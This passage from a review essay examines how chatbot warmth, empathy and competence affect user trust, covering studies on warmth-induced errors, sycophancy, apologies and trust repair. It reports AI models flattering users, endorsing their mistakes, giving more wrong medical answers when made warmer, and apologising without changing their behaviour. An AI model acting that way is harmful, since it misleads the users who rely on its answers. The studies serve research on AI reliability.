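A warm chatbot may also seem to have feelings, which could affect trust. In a study of 410 people in the United States, Colombatto and colleagues examined how this impression relates to trust. Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and guilt. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

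The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice and could change their answer. They believed the advice came from ChatGPT, but it came from people who had answered the questions earlier. The advice and the participants were each right about 62% of the time. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

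People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice considerably more often, but those who thought it was more capable of experiences such as emotion did so somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, and therefore a worse source of facts.

The more conscious participants thought ChatGPT was, the more they said they trusted it in general (*r* = 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice, and if anything slightly less likely (*r* = −0.10).

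These are correlations, and no experiment made ChatGPT more or less emotional, so other differences between people could explain them. For example, people who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and also took less of its advice. Still, the results don't support the idea that people follow a chatbot's factual advice because they think it has feelings. Warmth could affect reliance in other ways, since a user can find a chatbot pleasant without believing it feels anything.

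### Whether warmth is a sign of reliability

If warmer chatbots were also more accurate, relying on them more would do no harm. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a model warmer changes how often it is right. Their method was as follows:

1. They took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies.
2. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and factual accuracy. They compared a sample of 50 with the originals.
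3. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o itself and four models of different sizes from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.
4. They gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.
5. They repeated the questions with additions, such as a sentence in which the user expressed sadness or stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

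To confirm that the training had worked, the researchers compared how likely a text was after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on every task, with the largest increase, 8.6 percentage points, on medical questions. The table shows the average gap between the warm and original versions for different kinds of message.

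| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. None of these averages is near 30, which presumably reflects particular models and conditions, so the averages are a better guide to what a typical user could expect. If the original version of the tenant's chatbot gave 20 wrong answers to every 100 messages from sad users, the warm version would give about 32.

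Training a model on anything can damage its abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, and were always lower than the warm models'. The training process alone therefore can't explain the warm models' extra errors. Their shorter replies can't explain them either, because adjusting for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

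Apart from the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. A buyer who looked only at those scores would not know that the warm version was more likely to give a worried user wrong medical information.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned the connection between warmth and inaccuracy from people. People who want to be kind in writing often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone, so a model that learns from their writing may pick up both habits. People who rate models' answers during training may also reward kindness over correctness. If so, developers could break the link by training models on examples of people who are both warm and honest, such as skilled therapists, though nobody has yet shown whether that would work.

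Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. In the worst case, one model's accuracy still fell by 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more careful methods to give newer models a personality.

The experiment compared versions of the same model, so it doesn't show that the warmest chatbot on the market is the least accurate. A friendly new model may well be right more often than a curt old one. But the tenant can't compare her chatbot with a colder version of itself. At best, its warm manner is no evidence either way about whether it has the deadline right, and she is most likely to encounter that warmth when she is upset, which is also when the difference in accuracy is greatest.

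### Sycophancy and trust

Much of the harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment came from sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users to please them. A chatbot can be sycophantic without being warm, for example by endorsing a user's mistake in a dry tone.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested warmth and agreement separately. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had described a conflict and other users had judged them to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or did not, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

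Replies that took the participant's side made them feel about 62% more "in the right" and 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Style had no significant effect on either. The effects were similar but weaker when 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also trusted sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again.

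An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), adds that the friendly style had a modest effect on how people perceived the AI. So in this experiment, warmth changed people's impressions of the AI, while agreement changed their judgements as well.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. The default had no special instructions, one version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version.

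In one task, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, rating it 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3. They did not rate the sycophantic versions above the default, perhaps because the default was already quite sycophantic. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not detectably depend on which version they used.

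People seem to have trusted the more reliable agent less, but the evidence is indirect. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but measured trust during conversations about opinions, where participants could not have seen that the accuracy-first version was more accurate. The instructions also changed both that version's tone and its readiness to disagree, and either change could have reduced trust in it.

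Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept a balanced view. Agreement raised trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral, but lowered it when the chatbot was complimentary, because the chatbot then seemed less authentic. People seem to discount agreement when it comes with flattery, so agreement without flattery may mislead them more.

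This doesn't necessarily contradict Jones and colleagues' finding that flattery was associated with successful persuasion. Their chatbot argued for an assigned answer and usually stuck to it, so it often complimented participants while disagreeing with them. Compliments may seem more sincere when the adviser doesn't also give in to the other person's view.

Sycophancy can also distort what users learn even when everything the chatbot says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how this happens when a chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's idea instead of examples typical of the world. Suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule about numbers. She thinks the rule is equally likely to allow only even numbers or any number. It actually allows any number. She mentions the even-number idea, and the chatbot gives her five examples that obey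 the rule, all of them even.

If she assumes the chatbot picked the examples at random, each one should double the odds in favour of her rule, because a random example would always be even if her rule were true, but only half the time if the other were. After five examples the odds are 32 to 1, and she is 97% sure of a rule that is false. She reasoned correctly from the examples but was wrong about how the chatbot chose them. In the paper's experiment, people using an ordinary chatbot did no better at discovering a rule than people using one instructed to confirm their ideas, and both groups became too confident.

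### Where support is the task

Most of these experiments add warmth to an answer that would be equally useful without it. That is reasonable for a quiz about animals, but less so when someone tells a chatbot that her father has died. She may not need any facts, and if she wants comfort, a cold reply fails at the task. Mayer and colleagues define ability as specific to a domain, and in this domain it includes recognising what someone feels and responding well, so expressed empathy is direct evidence of capability. Colombatto and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to such conversations. They suggest that people taking advice about relationships or mental health may care more about an AI's capacity for emotion than about its intelligence.

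A user can also judge an agent's emotional support better than its legal or medical advice. If a chatbot tells the tenant that she sounds angry when she is frightened, she knows at once that it has misunderstood her. Without anyone else's help, she can build up a record of how well it understands her. She is less able to judge whether the conversations are doing her good, since they could make her feel better tonight and still leave her more isolated in a year.

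Even when the goal is support, empathy does not require agreement. A counsellor can tell a client that his anger makes sense and also that he owes his sister an apology. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who felt more in the right after a sycophantic reply may have felt supported, but they were less willing to repair a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models more often wrongly affirm users in personal-advice conversations, so an agent built for support may be especially prone to this mistake.

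In many conversations, people need both support and facts. The tenant, for example, is upset and also needs a date. If the chatbot comforts her well, she has good reason to return to it when she is upset, but no more reason than before to believe that she has ninety days.

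## Empathy after a failure

If the tenant has only thirty days, not the ninety her chatbot told her, the chatbot can still influence what she does next. It might apologize, explain where the wrong date came from or blame the housing office. Such attempts to restore trust after a failure are called trust repair. A sympathetic manner before a failure might also protect trust, by making people more willing to forgive a mistake.

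### An agent that names animals

Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, tested how empathy and a series of successes and failures together affect trust in an agent. They paid 200 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site 62 yen each (about 44 US cents) to watch five videos, or phases, in which an animated robot named the animals in three pictures. The robot got all three right in phases 1, 3 and 5, and all three wrong in phases 2 and 4.

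For about half the participants, the robot made joyful gestures and confident comments when it succeeded, and looked disappointed and made excuses when it failed. For the other participants, it showed none of these reactions. Tsumura and Yamada treat the reactions as empathy.

After each phase, participants rated how well eleven words described the robot, each on a scale from 1 to 7, so the total could range from 11 to 77. Eight of the words, such as "reliable" and "skilled", measured cognitive trust, and the other three, "secure", "comfortable" and "content", measured emotional trust. The table gives the averages for the 198 people in the analysis.

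| Phase | Right answers | Right so far | Trust, robot with reactions | Trust, robot without reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 56.3 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 50% | 26.9 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 67% | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 50% | 30.5 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 60% | 53.8 | 57.9 |

Averaged over the five phases, trust was almost the same in both groups, at 44.9 with the reactions and 44.7 without them. Tsumura and Yamada measured effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for after removing the variation due to the other factors. It was 0.756 for the series of successes and failures, 0.0001 for the reactions alone, and 0.054 for the interaction, which is how much the effect of the reactions depended on the phase.

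From phase 1 to phase 2, trust fell by 35.8 points without the robot's reactions and by 29.4 points with them, so the reactions reduced the loss by about a fifth. Trust also rose less after successes when the robot reacted. People trusted the reacting robot about 5 points more than the other one after each failure, but about 4 points less after the successes in phases 3 and 5. In the prediction-error model of trust, these smaller changes correspond to a learning rate of roughly 0.6 instead of 0.7.

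Trust also recovered without empathy, and to a higher level, so the smaller swings do not show that empathy repaired it. When the robot without reactions succeeded in phase 3, trust in it rose by 39 points, to above its level before the failure. By phase 5, trust in that robot was almost exactly back at its starting level, while trust in the reacting robot was 2.5 points below its starting level. In both groups, the robot restored trust by getting the next three animals right.

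Tsumura and Yamada had also predicted that trust would be less likely to rise after a mistake. They reported that the data did not support this, because participants' trust followed the latest phase. They later replaced this prediction with one that a success restores trust after a mistake, and counted the new one as supported by the same data. The data fit the new prediction, but they are a weaker test of it than if it had been made beforehand.

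### Whether steadier trust is more appropriate trust

Tsumura and Yamada conclude that empathy helps build "appropriate" trust, which they describe as trust that suits the agent's performance. Their evidence is that trust stayed closer to its phase 1 level when the robot reacted. But participants gave their phase 1 ratings after seeing the robot perform perfectly. The robot got only nine of its fifteen answers right over the whole experiment, so it isn't clear that trust near the phase 1 level was appropriate.

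A fairer test compares trust with the robot's accuracy. The comparison is rough, because "reliable" and "comfortable" are not probabilities and group averages hide how far each person's trust was from the robot's accuracy. The next table puts trust on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible rating) to 100 (the highest) and shows its average distance from three measures of the robot's accuracy. The last column is for an imaginary participant who ignores the videos and always marks the middle of the scale.

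| Accuracy measure | Robot with reactions | Robot without reactions | Always marking the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right so far | 17 | 22 | 15 |
| Share right in the phase just seen | 30 | 24 | 50 |
| Share right in the next phase | 71 | 77 | 50 |

If people should trust the robot according to its whole record, the reactions helped a little, reducing the average gap between trust ratings and that record from 22 points to 17. However, a participant who paid no attention would have had an even smaller gap. The reactions moved ratings towards the middle, and because the robot's record stayed between 50% and 67% after the first phase, almost anything with that effect would have looked like an improvement.

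If people should instead base their trust on the robot's current performance, the reactions made that trust less accurate. This would be the right standard for a machine with a loose cable, whose latest results are more informative than its average. But someone deciding whether to use the robot again cares most about how it will do next, and by that standard both groups did badly. Because the phases alternated between success and failure, participants trusted the robot most just before it failed and least just before it succeeded. They could hardly have predicted this pattern at first, though by phase 4 an attentive viewer might have guessed it.

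Tsumura and Yamada's experiment cannot show whether empathy makes trust more appropriate, because all participants saw the same sequence of results. To test this, an experiment would need at least two agents, one reliable and one unreliable, and empathy would have to bring trust closer to each agent's actual reliability. If empathy only reduced every loss of trust, it would help people judge the reliable agent but mislead them about the unreliable one.

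### What the participants saw

It is also doubtful that the experiment was about empathy. The robot expressed feelings about its own performance, rejoicing when it succeeded and making excuses when it failed, but it did not respond to what the participant felt. Participants also had little reason to feel much, since nothing depended on the animals' names.

Participants did not find the robot very empathic either. They answered twelve questions about its capacity for empathy, with a possible total between 12 and 60. The reacting robot scored 29.9 and the other 26.9, both below the midpoint of 36. Tsumura and Yamada acknowledge the low scores and suggest that the robot's face was hard to read.

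The reactions combined gestures, emotion and excuses, and any of these could have produced the result alone. Excuses might have reduced the loss of trust after failures by suggesting that the pictures were unusually difficult. Confident remarks straight after three mistakes might have irritated people, which would explain the lower trust in phases 3 and 5. If both happened, the steadier ratings would come from two unrelated and opposite effects. Testing one robot that gestured without emotion and another that made excuses in a flat voice would have helped to separate these effects.

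Finally, the participants only watched. They did not choose whether to use the robot's answers and lost nothing when it was wrong, so the experiment did not measure reliance. Whether it measured trust is debatable, because trust requires vulnerability under Lee and See's definition. The ratings may have been closer to an assessment of the robot's latest performance, which would also explain why they changed so much.

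### Human-likeness as a buffer

Older research suggests that people may keep trusting a human-like agent for longer. In *Almost Human* (de Visser et al., 2016), an agent presented as a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. Across three experiments, trust in the more human-like agents broke down less readily, especially when participants were more uncertain. When the agents used human-like trust repair, the differences between them largely disappeared. Appearance may therefore matter less once an agent responds to its mistakes.

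*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports a replication that found much less resilience. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. On each trial, they guessed alone, saw the agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The agents' reliability fell in steps from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and 0%. Trust declined somewhat differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

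In both experiments, continued trust counts as "resilience", which makes it sound desirable. But by the end of the replication, the agents were wrong every time, and a learner who kept trusting them would have memorised many wrong translations. The buffer would be useful only if the agents' decline were temporary, and neither experiment included a recovery.

Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, did include one, and they measured what people risked as well as what they said. Their 132 students in China had 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds and decided how many to invest in digital art on the advice of a chatbot named Tobi, which was actually a research assistant typing from a script. Tobi acted either as a friend, using casual language, or as a servant who called the participant "master". The investments lost money in rounds 4 and 6 and made a profit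 in the other rounds.

In the first round, before participants knew how good the advice was, they invested 76 coins with the friendly chatbot and 66 with the servant chatbot. After the first loss, trust ratings fell by 1.5 points out of 10 for the friendly chatbot and 2.6 for the servant chatbot. However, the drop in investment was not significantly smaller with the friendly chatbot, and neither measure recovered faster with it. The paper's abstract cites stable investments as evidence that the friendly chatbot made trust easier to repair, but the results do not support that claim.

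The loss lowered people's ratings much more than their investments. Across both groups, the average rating fell from 8.2 to 6.2 out of 10, while the average investment fell from 76 coins to 71. Perhaps participants felt let down but still thought the advice was their best option. Sensible advice can also lose money, so a loss is weaker evidence against an adviser than a misnamed animal is against a robot. The friendly manner seems to have made participants less disappointed without changing their investment decisions.

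### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Most research on trust repair compares four things that an agent can say after a failure. The tenant's chatbot could use any of them.

| Strategy | What the chatbot might say | What it would tell her about its next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong deadline." | Nothing by itself |
| Denial | "The date was right when I gave it." | That the chatbot is reliable, if the denial is true |
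| Explanation | "I used the rule for commercial leases." | Which other answers may be wrong |
| Promise | "I'll check the current rules from now on." | That it will improve, if it can keep the promise |

The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot used one of the four strategies. By the third, no strategy had fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Words therefore have a limited ability to repair trust, though a strategy may still have some effect.

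The evidence on which strategy works best is mixed, as *When Robots Say No* (2025) notes in discussing an earlier review. This may be partly because people draw different conclusions from the same words. In *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, Harris (2023) gave participants written scenarios in which an AI teammate either apologised for a failure or denied it. Participants considered the cause of the failure more lasting when the AI denied it, which makes sense because an agent that does not recognise a mistake is unlikely to correct it. A follow-up with live teams was too small to be conclusive.

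Studies also disagree about whether an agent should accept the blame. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation task by Bai and Chen in which a robot restored the most trust by blaming outside factors. In contrast, the 512 participants in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) reported more trust repair when an AI doctor blamed itself. How human the agent seems may explain the difference. Kim and Song found that human-like agents restored more trust by blaming themselves and machine-like agents by blaming their surroundings, perhaps because people want remorse from an agent that seems like a person but an explanation of what went wrong from one that seems like a machine.

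Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to real empathy than the animal-naming robot's reactions. After the failure, the AI doctor offered either information or emotional support. Participants reported more trust repair after emotional support, and also when the doctor was human-like. But these were reports of restored trust, and a patient who has received bad medical advice may need to know what was wrong with it more than she needs comfort.

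Promising to do better can also reduce trust if the agent fails again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot made such a promise and then failed a second time. Trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its first failure at all, because the promise had given people a definite expectation.

Among people, trust seems to recover mainly through good conduct. *Promises and Lies*, a laboratory study, found that consistently trustworthy actions could restore trust after a breach, and that a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the breach also involved deception, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and consistent good behaviour. Without deception, trust recovered much as it did with the animal-naming robot, which regained trust by getting answers right whether or not it made excuses.

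### Apologies from language models

Language models can apologise in more varied and specific ways than the robots in older experiments. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies in a fictional user's conversations. The chatbot had misstated the time of a reservation, invented an academic reference or suggested stereotypically female careers to a woman. It then gave one of three apologies before correcting the mistake:

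- A rote apology contained only "I'm sorry".
- An explanatory apology also gave the cause, such as a mix-up over time zones.
- An empathic apology described how the mistake might have affected the user.

Participants preferred explanations overall and after the reservation failure, but they preferred empathy after the biased career advice. Some thought blaming biased training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented reference, no difference was clear after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

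These were preferences about wording. Participants also rated whether they would trust the chatbot's next answer after each kind of mistake, and they were more willing to after the wrong reservation time than after the biased advice or the invented reference. But the researchers did not measure whether the type of apology affected this. Every apology also came with a successful correction, which real users need most and cannot count on. When the chatbot had invented a reference, it explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. Some participants who rejected explanatory apologies said the explanation made the chatbot less credible. That is the right reaction to this explanation, because a chatbot that does not check its references may well invent another, so a good explanation can serve the user even if it reduces trust.

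An apology should raise trust only if better behaviour follows it. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined whether it does, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told two copies of the same language model how the previous round had gone and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. The copies then saw each other's messages and chose their next moves. The table shows how often a model cooperated after a round in which both copies had defected.

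| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Almost always apologised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Almost always apologised |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude was a sign that it would probably cooperate. Mistral cooperated far more often when it did not apologise, so someone who read its apology as they would a friend's would be misled. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated nearly every time they apologised, but they apologised in nearly every case, so a partner could learn nothing from the apology beyond what their record already showed.

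In a further experiment, the models could back up an apology by taking on some of the other player's penalty. This should make the apology more credible, but its effect also varied by model. When only one copy had defected, compensation preceded mutual cooperation if it came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not if it came from Claude or Mistral.

Defecting in a game is a choice, whereas a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline has usually made a mistake, and it may be unable to do better next time however sincere it sounds. The models were also playing against copies of themselves, so their apologies to human users may predict their behaviour better or worse. A user who sees a single apology cannot tell whether better behaviour will follow.

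### When softening a loss of trust helps

Suppose there are two kinds of chatbot. A sound one is right 95% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. The tenant is 80% sure that hers is sound. By Bayes' rule, she should be only 29% sure of that after one wrong answer, which gives the next answer about a 63% chance of being right.

Now the chatbot apologises with great sympathy. If a sound chatbot and a faulty one would give the same apology, it should not affect her estimate. Suppose it still persuades her that there is a 50% chance her chatbot is sound, which raises her expectation for the next answer to 73%. This moves her closer to the truth if the chatbot is sound and further away if it is faulty, and she cannot tell from the apology which has happened.

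Empathy that softens the loss of trust after a failure is most useful when people would otherwise overreact. For example, a hospital might abandon an accurate system after one conspicuous error and return to a method that makes more errors. A little forgiveness would then prevent harm. But if people forgive agents because of their manner, they may forgive some whose failures weren't flukes.

An explanation can do more than empathy because it can show people whether a failure should lower their trust, and in which tasks. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a message in which a robot attributes a wrong delivery to a smudged camera and adds, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again." If true, this gives people a reason to discount the failure, and they can check it by looking at the lens. If a tenant's chatbot says it mistakenly used the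 rule for commercial leases, she knows to recheck its other answers about her lease but has no new reason to doubt its help with her spreadsheet. A false explanation would mislead people about what to trust, and experiments that measure only how much trust an explanation restores cannot show whether it informed people or misled them.

The case for softening weakens as failures accumulate. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with an expressive robot on construction-style tasks. After one failure, 90% were willing to let it try again, but after two, only 63% were. Their caution is reasonable. In the tenant's case, a second wrong answer in a row would leave only a 4% chance that her chatbot was sound. If a second apology worked as well as the first, it would hide a fault she had nearly enough evidence to recognise.

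Esterwood concluded from the three-mistake experiment that researchers need more effective repair strategies, since people may otherwise never give an improved robot another chance. But if the robot has not improved, people are right to stay wary after three mistakes. Esterwood also recommended that the robot master the task before it tries to regain people's trust, which addresses both cases.

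## How the three compare in weight

Suppose the tenant can choose between a kinder chatbot and one that scored higher on the law exam. Kindness and exam scores may both raise trust, but predicting her choice requires knowing which raises it more. To find out, researchers have to vary both and compare the effects. The few who have done so reached results that seem to conflict, partly because they use "warmth" to mean different things.

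### Competence, warmth and empathy side by side

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, compared four traits of one chatbot. Their 115 participants, mostly of student age, had more than 2,000 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. The procedure was as follows:

1. Each participant received one topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationship advice.
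2. For 58 participants, the chatbot varied in warmth and competence. For the other 57, it varied in cognitive and affective empathy. The researchers instructed it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each trait, which made nine combinations in each group.
3. After two exchanges with each combination, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on several questions, including "To what extent do you trust this AI?"

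The table shows how much the average rating rose when a trait went from its lowest level to its highest.

| Trait | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness | Closeness to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.3 | 3.0 | No clear effect | 0.4 |
| Warmth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Affective empathy | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.5 | 0.3 |

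Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Warmth had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, while competence had no detectable effect. A chatbot can therefore seem much more human without becoming much more trusted. Warmth raised trust about as much for an incompetent chatbot as for a competent one.

Trust rose by 2.0 points between minimal and medium competence, but by only 0.3 between medium and maximal. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust above the medium level. The overall 2.3-point effect of competence therefore mainly reflects the difference between a poor chatbot and a decent one, and most users don't face that choice.

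It is doubtful that cognitive empathy itself raised trust. The instruction to show more of it raised participants' ratings of how well the chatbot understood their perspective by only 0.3 points, but it raised ratings of competence by 0.8. A rough calculation suggests that competence could explain the whole effect. The results for the warmth and competence group fit this formula:

rise in trust = 0.75 × rise in perceived competence + 0.11 × rise in perceived warmth

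For the other group, the formula predicts that cognitive empathy would raise trust by about 0.6 points and that affective empathy would barely change it. Cognitive empathy actually raised trust by 0.5 points, and affective empathy had no clear effect. The calculation assumes that people's impressions caused their trust and that both groups formed trust in the same way. The experiment tested neither assumption. But if the calculation is roughly right, a chatbot that understood what users were asking gained trust because its answers seemed more skilful. By the same formula, about half of warmth's small effect came from making the chatbot seem more competent.

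*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports a similar ranking for a different outcome, people's interest in trying an AI system they had only read a description of. Competence accounted for 34% of the variation in interest and warmth for 4%. Average interest was 2.6 for a competent but cold system and 1.6 for a warm but incompetent one. Participants also rated how positively they expected to behave towards the system. Warmth raised this rating by 1.2 points if the system was competent, but by only 0.15 if it was not.

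### What the meta-analyses add

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) combined the results of many studies of trust in robots into an average effect. They had noticed that soldiers trusted some robots far more than others. One bomb disposal unit gave its robot promotions and Purple Hearts, while an armed robot sent to Iraq in 2007 was never used in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and soldiers did not trust it to be safe.

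Hancock and colleagues compared a robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, with its other attributes, such as its personality, its distance from the user and how human it seemed. In studies that measured correlations, performance correlated with trust at 0.34 and the other attributes at 0.03. In experiments, improving performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and changing the other attributes raised it by 0.47.

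The experiments give much weaker support for ranking performance first. Converted to correlations in the usual way, their results are about 0.33 for performance and 0.23 for the other attributes. The performance estimate also comes from only two experiments, compared with eight for the other attributes.

Later meta-analyses have not settled which of the three matters most. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) kept the earlier division into human, robot and contextual factors and added further influences within each. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from robots to AI in general, using 65 articles. In that analysis, reliability and human-likeness both predicted trust, and some influences on trust had no bearing on how well the AI performed. In *Trust in AI*, a 2021 talk about that work, Hancock called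 the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" and warned that designers could use the model to increase trust even in malevolent systems.

Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 effect sizes from 104 articles and found the opposite order. The average correlation with trust was 0.32 for human-likeness and 0.24 for performance. The margins of error overlap, and removing one unusual study lowers the figure for human-likeness to 0.28, so the two are best treated as equal. Yu counted the quality of an AI's information separately from its performance, though many people would consider it part of capability. Its correlation with trust was 0.37, the highest of any AI-related factor.

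The correlations also vary widely between settings. Yu estimates that in 80% of settings the true correlation between performance and trust lies between −0.09 and 0.56. That range is far wider than the gap between the average correlations for performance and human-likeness, so the setting probably matters more than which of the two a designer improves.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes, covering more than 119,000 people, to study whether people accept AI as a substitute for a human. Capability and human-likeness both influenced acceptance. Acceptance differs from trust, though, because someone may accept an AI system they don't trust much if it is cheap or convenient.

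These categories match the three kinds of evidence only loosely. Human-likeness is a poor substitute for empathy. Performance covers both an agent's record and its demonstrated capability, so an average for performance cannot show which of them affects trust more. The experiments on stated and observed accuracy address that question more directly, and in them both affected trust.

### When people choose the warmer system

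The best evidence against putting competence first comes from studies in which people had to choose. Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021), in *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, ran a series of studies in which participants chose between AI systems, and more of them preferred a high-warmth system to a high-competence one. Technion's *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*, the university's summary of the work, puts the total at over 1,600 participants and describes a choice between two systems that recommended car insurance:

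| | Warmer system | More competent system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To help people like the participant | To help insurance agents make better offers |
| Method | An algorithm | A state-of-the-art neural network |
| Training data | 1,000 insurance plans | 1,000,000 insurance plans |

Most participants chose the warmer system, even though the other had learned from a thousand times as much data.

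McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, found that participants preferred warmth when their own earnings were at stake. They recruited 501 people for three experiments with a game called Coins, in which two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins. In the standard version, a player earns one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

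The participants played with AI agents that McKee and colleagues had trained. Selfish agents pursued only their own score, while prosocial agents also valued the other player's. Some agents of each type played steadily, and others had half their moves replaced at random, which made them clumsy. After each round, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was.

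In the first two experiments, 200 participants played with all four agents and said which they preferred. They favoured agents they considered warmer and, unexpectedly, tended to favour those they considered less competent. In the third experiment, 301 participants played one round with a single agent and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each step up in rated warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.1, enough to raise a 50% chance of playing with it again to 68%. Rated competence had no detectable effect (*p* = 0.88).

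Participants' impressions of the agent predicted their choice better than their score with it did. The choice is stronger evidence than a preference stated on a questionnaire because it determined how they would play the next paid round.

### Whose interests an agent serves

The agents in Coins did not speak. Participants saw a prosocial agent as warm because it mostly left the other player's coins alone, which they took as a sign of good intentions. McKee and colleagues define warmth as how well an actor's goals align with one's own. Gilad and colleagues define it as an AI system's perceived intent and, for systems without a face or voice, varied it by changing whom the system primarily benefits. For example, a navigation app might send a driver along an untested road to collect data for itself, or give her the best route it has.

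In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) report nine studies of how people see AI systems, from robot vacuum cleaners to chess programs. People saw systems as warmer when the systems pursued interests aligned with human ones. This is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, and quite different from the greetings, praise and sympathy that made the chatbots warm in Yazan and colleagues' experiments.

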